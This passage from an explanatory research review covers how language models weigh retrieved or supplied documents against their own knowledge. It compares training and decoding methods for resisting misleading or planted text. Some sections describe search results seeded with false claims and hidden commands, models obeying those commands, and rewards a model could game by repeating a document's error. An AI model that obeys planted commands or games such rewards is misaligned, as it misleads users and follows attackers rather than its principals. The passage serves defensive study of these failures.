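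1. The researchers ran a model on 5,000 other questions and kept ones that it answered wrongly when the text was misleading.
2. That wrong response became the rejected one. The preferred response was the model's own right answer to the version without text. If the model had no usable right answer, they obtained one by adding a private diagnostic note to the prompt.
3. They attached the same two responses to all four versions of the question, so that each version made up a quarter of the training data.
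4. Training then adjusted the model's weights to reduce a loss for each pair.

The loss depends on how far the probabilities have moved since training began:

margin = 0.1 × [log(preferred now / preferred at start) − log(rejected now / rejected at start)]

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response becomes ten times more probable and the rejected one ten times less probable, the margin rises to 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49.

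The table compares SCOPE with two simpler remedies: a sentence in the prompt warning that the added text may be unreliable, and DPO on the misleading versions alone.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B: flip rate | No text | Correct text | Llama-3.2-3B: flip rate | No text | Correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 94.5% | 98.1% | 31.5% | 69.5% | 78.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 21.6% | 69.0% | 77.2% |
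| Misleading pairs only | 19.1% | 91.7% | 95.4% | 23.3% | 70.9% | 56.4% |
| Balanced pairs (SCOPE) | 16.3% | 95.0% | 98.1% | 20.6% | 72.0% | 80.0% |

The warning alone produced most of the drop in the flip rate. SCOPE lowered the rate slightly further, and accuracy on the other three versions did not fall in either model.

Training on misleading pairs alone cut Llama's accuracy with correct text from 78.5 to 56.4 per cent. If Llama had ignored the text, it would have scored about 70.9 per cent, the same as without it. It scored 14.5 points less, so it must often have moved away from the right answer because the text stated it. In Bayesian terms, it treated a statement of an answer as evidence against that answer, which goes beyond the broad distrust of context that Sun and colleagues describe as the risk. Training did nothing to discourage this rule because it works on every misleading example.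 Qwen lost only 2.7 points, and the researchers trained each model once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The balanced pairs penalise this rule, but they give a model little reason to learn anything from a document. In 1,311 of Qwen's 1,393 training questions, the preferred response was the one Qwen had given without any text. A model that ignored all text would therefore satisfy about 94 per cent of Qwen's training pairs and 62 per cent of Llama's. The test results fit this. Correct text raised Qwen's accuracy by 3.6 points before training and 3.1 points after, and Llama's by 9.0 and 8.0 points. The changes after training are within the margin of error, so SCOPE seems to have preserved the models' use of correct text without improving it.

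### When memory and text give the same answer

Ordinary training can also fail to distinguish between using supplied text and recalling what the model learned earlier. Instruction tuning is further training on example requests with good responses, and developers expect it to make a model rely more on the text a user supplies. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that this reliance rises at first and then falls as instruction tuning continues. The fall begins early, while scores on standard benchmarks are still improving. They observed this pattern in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models and with three widely used training datasets.

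Goyal and colleagues trace the fall in reliance on supplied text to training examples in which the text agrees with what the model already knows. If the model is given an article about France and asked for the country's capital, it can produce "Paris" from the article or from memory. Both earn the same reward, so training can strengthen the model's reliance on memory even though the example was meant to teach it to use the article.

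Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) report a related loss in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They found that few examples in three instruction-tuning datasets depended on the supplied text, so they added a special token to those that did. After training, the model relies more on the supplied text when the user's prompt contains that token. A developer can therefore choose which requests should give the text more weight, but the model does not learn to judge which texts deserve it.

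*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to train the model on passages that contradict its memory and reward it for giving the passage's answer. The model can then earn the reward only by reading the passage. But the same examples also teach it to give up a right answer when a document is wrong.

### Rewarding a document's influence

Some developers reward reliance on documents directly. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use reinforcement learning with a reward based on how much a document affects the model's answer. They start with a set of documents in which they know which ones support the right answer. They remove each supporting document in turn and find the one whose removal lowers the answer's probability most. The document's contribution is

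log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except that one)

The reward is this contribution divided by the square root of the answer's length, or zero if the contribution is too small.

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9 with the document. If the probability without it is 0.01, the contribution is log 90, or 4.5. If the probability without it is 0.8, the contribution is only 0.12. The reward therefore favours answers that the document makes much more likely over answers the model would probably have given without it.

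Tan and colleagues recognised that a model could earn this reward by repeating a document's mistake, so they also tried multiplying the reward by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this combined reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 85.0 per cent on seven sets of questions, compared with 83.6 per cent when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. Multiplying removes the reward for repeating a false document, but a right answer from memory still earns almost nothing. They acknowledge that their method may penalise a model for correctly contradicting a false document.

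### Reinforcement learning on contaminated search results

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, rewarded a model for using the good parts of a search result and rejecting the bad parts. They took 1,300 training questions from three existing sets and built search results for them that mix supporting evidence with false summaries, outdated claims, bad advice about which evidence to use, and hidden commands. Each attempt earned

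- 1 for a complete, right answer that adopted none of the planted material,
- 0 for a refusal or a wrong answer that didn't come from the planted material,
- −1 for adopting planted material, obeying a hidden command or failing to search.

If a claim has a probability p of being sound and is otherwise planted, a model that relies on it to answer receives an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is above one half. The reward therefore trains the model to judge each claim in a document separately. A model that ignored the search results would also score worse, because the questions require facts that it often lacks. On ordinary questions from one of the same sources, the model gave exactly the right answer 60 per cent of the time with the passages and 18 per cent without them.

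The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B in two ways: fixed rules assigned the rewards in one, and another language model assigned them in the other. The share of fully successful answers rose only slightly, from 22.5 per cent to 25.5 per cent with the rules and 26.5 per cent with the other model. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the nine comparisons the researchers had planned. Training also did not reduce how often the model obeyed hidden commands, which was 5.1 per cent of the time before training and 6.5 and 5.8 per cent after.

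The original model answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, but most of these correct responses contained a planted phrase. Some of these phrases may have been harmless, because the scoring program also searched the model's reasoning, where a model might quote a false claim to examine it, and excused the phrase only if a word such as "false" or "not" appeared nearby. The training was also short, with roughly 1,000 groups of eight attempts, while some of the puzzle-world runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used 25,600 groups.

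After training, the researchers audited their test and found that the program that built it could insert a sentence that did not support the answer and label it trusted evidence. Correcting this changed the evidence in 233 of the 325 test questions. They discarded the old scores and retested the same trained models. Such mislabeling can reverse what a test measures, because a model could lose points for rightly rejecting an unsupported statement.

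### Comparing confidence in two sources

In 2024, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, proposed a standard they called situated faithfulness. A model meets it by answering correctly whether the document is right or wrong. Their score gives equal weight to accuracy with true documents and accuracy with false ones. Since a false document cannot help a model with a question it can't answer, the highest possible score is

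(100% + accuracy without documents) / 2

Unlike MIST's questions, theirs included many whose answers the models did not know, so ignoring documents hurt accuracy on those questions. GPT-4o scored 70.8 per cent without documents but 53.9 per cent when it read them in the ordinary way. Prompts that asked it to judge the document against its own knowledge raised the latter score by up to 24.2 points.

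Llama-3-8B was worse at such judgements, so Huang and colleagues trained it on pairs of arguments, one preferred and one rejected. When the model's own answer was wrong, they gave it a true document and used its explanation of why the document was right as the preferred argument. They then told it, falsely, that the document was wrong and its own answer right, and used the argument it produced as the rejected one. When the model's answer was right and the document wrong, they did the reverse.

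This training rewards arguments that reach the correct answer, whichever source supplied it. The preferred argument sometimes follows the document and sometimes the model's memory, so the model can't fit every pair by always favouring one source. The model's score rose from 53.5 to 62.4 per cent, out of a possible 73.7. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) describes a similar approach that trains a model on debates between several models, rewarding the right answer and making the wrong candidates less probable.

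### Choosing a source without training

Some methods leave the model unchanged and choose between its answer from memory and its answer with documents. *TrustMargin*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), bases the choice on two differences in log probability, each averaged over the tokens of an answer.

- The prior margin compares the two answers when the model sees only the question. It is negative if memory prefers its own answer.
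- The evidence margin measures how much each answer gains when the model sees the question together with the passages, compared with the passages alone, and then takes the difference. This stops a name from winning merely because the passages mention it often.

The method chooses the answer from the documents if

prior margin + 0.5 × evidence margin > −1.5

For one-token answers, if memory favours its own answer by 10 to 1, the document's answer wins when the evidence favours it by more than about 5 to 1. If memory favours its own answer by 100 to 1, the evidence must exceed about 500 to 1. The researchers chose these weights in advance rather than using a reward to train them, and the threshold of −1.5 gives every document the same advantage, however reliable documents are in a particular collection.

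With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 42.6 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers, compared with 37.3 from memory alone and 36.3 when always using documents. This closed about 41 per cent of the gap between the better single source and always choosing the better of the two answers. When the researchers replaced most of the passages with random ones, the method relied on documents less often. But someone planting a document would write it to fit the question, so the evidence margin might well favour the planted document.

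AdaCAD, an earlier method, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document and amplifies the document's influence more when they differ more. Pham and Tran (2026) show in *Don't Pick a Winner* that this can fail because the measure of difference is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the document or the model's memory is wrong. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B could answer unaided, false documents led the model to a wrong answer 70 per cent of the time with AdaCAD and 20 per cent of the time without it.

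### When the share of false documents changes

A model trained on a fixed mix of documents also learns how often documents are false. Suppose half the training documents are false, and false documents are three times as likely as true ones to be unsigned. Three in four unsigned documents are then false, so the model is usually right to reject them. If only one document in a hundred is false after deployment, there will be 33 true unsigned documents for every false one, and rejecting them will be wrong 97 per cent of the time.

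In Huang and colleagues' results, Llama-3-8B averaged 91.8 per cent accuracy with true documents when it read them in the ordinary way, and 82.5 per cent after preference training. With false documents, it averaged 10.2 per cent when it read them in the ordinary way and 42.3 per cent after the training. If only the proportions of true and false documents changed, and not their character, its accuracy would be as follows.

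| Share of false documents | Ordinary reading | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 87.7% | 80.4% |
| 20% | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 62.4% |

The training helps only if more than about 23 per cent of documents are false. In the test, 50 per cent were false, and the training produced a gain of 11 points. It would produce a loss on a collection with few false documents.

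Pham and Tran prove this more generally. If a method does not take account of the share of right documents, f, its average score is

f × score with right documents + (1 − f) × score with wrong documents

This is a straight line in f. The best possible score for each f follows a curve that never falls below any such line, so a method that is best for one mix may be far from best for another. They tested 13 methods on questions whose documents they could make right or wrong, and scored each method by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With Qwen3.5-35B, methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 with right documents and between −57 and −74 with wrong ones. The two methods that relied first on memory scored −8 and −2 with wrong documents, but only 40 and 1 with right ones.

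Their remedy is to leave the share as a setting. If a model learned from a mix with a share f₀ of right documents and now faces a share f, the odds that a document is right need only one correction:

corrected odds = learned odds × [f / (1 − f)] / [f₀ / (1 − f₀)]

For the unsigned page, the learned odds were 1 to 3. With f₀ at 50 per cent and f at 99 per cent, the correction multiplies those odds by 99 and gives 33 to 1, as before.

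Pham and Tran built a system around this correction. The model first writes notes from its learned knowledge, a small trained network estimates how reliable each note is, and the system weighs the notes against the document. When given the true share f, which the other methods did not have, the system beat the best of them by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse, whatever the mix. It gained nothing on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

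The base rate matters less when a model can check a claim itself. If a model works out the price per unit in the MIST question, it can judge a solutions PDF without an estimate of how often such PDFs are wrong. Such checking may explain why SCOPE lost no accuracy with correct text, even though half of its training texts that named an answer were misleading. A model can't check claims this way on questions it can't answer unaided, and someone planting documents could choose to target those questions.

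### New kinds of deception

Correcting for the share of false documents, f, assumes that false documents still look like the ones in training. An adversary can change both their share and their appearance. If people who plant false documents start signing them, a missing signature no longer has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a page being false, and adjusting f won't reveal this.

There is little evidence that selective trust transfers to new attacks. Sun and colleagues tried SCOPE on three other sets of 300 questions. Llama's accuracy on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences rose from 80.7 to 90.7 per cent, but training on misleading pairs alone raised it to 90.0. The set closest to a new attack tests whether a model repeats a user's mistaken opinion. SCOPE had cut Qwen's flip rate for users' beliefs on MIST from 14.3 to 6.8 per cent, but on the new set the share of Qwen's answers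 that followed the user's opinion stayed at 18.0 per cent, and Llama's fell only from 14.3 to 14.0. None of these tests varied how often the added text was misleading.

Results from one test may not hold for another test of the same problem. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained a small add-on that gives a model information on how relevant a passage is, whether it looks factually consistent and whether the model could answer without it. They report that the add-on reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model's answers by 29.3 percentage points. When Pham and Tran ran the method with Llama on their own questions, it scored 17.0, while the same model scored 27.5 when it read the documents in the ordinary way.

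An operator could estimate the current share of false documents by regularly checking a sample against known answers. But the share can differ greatly between topics, as the hot-dog hoax showed, and someone who plants false documents about one question will hardly change the average for a whole collection. If 99 per cent of all documents are right but only half of those about one product are, a system that uses the average will put the odds that a document about that product is right at 99 to 1, when they are actually even.
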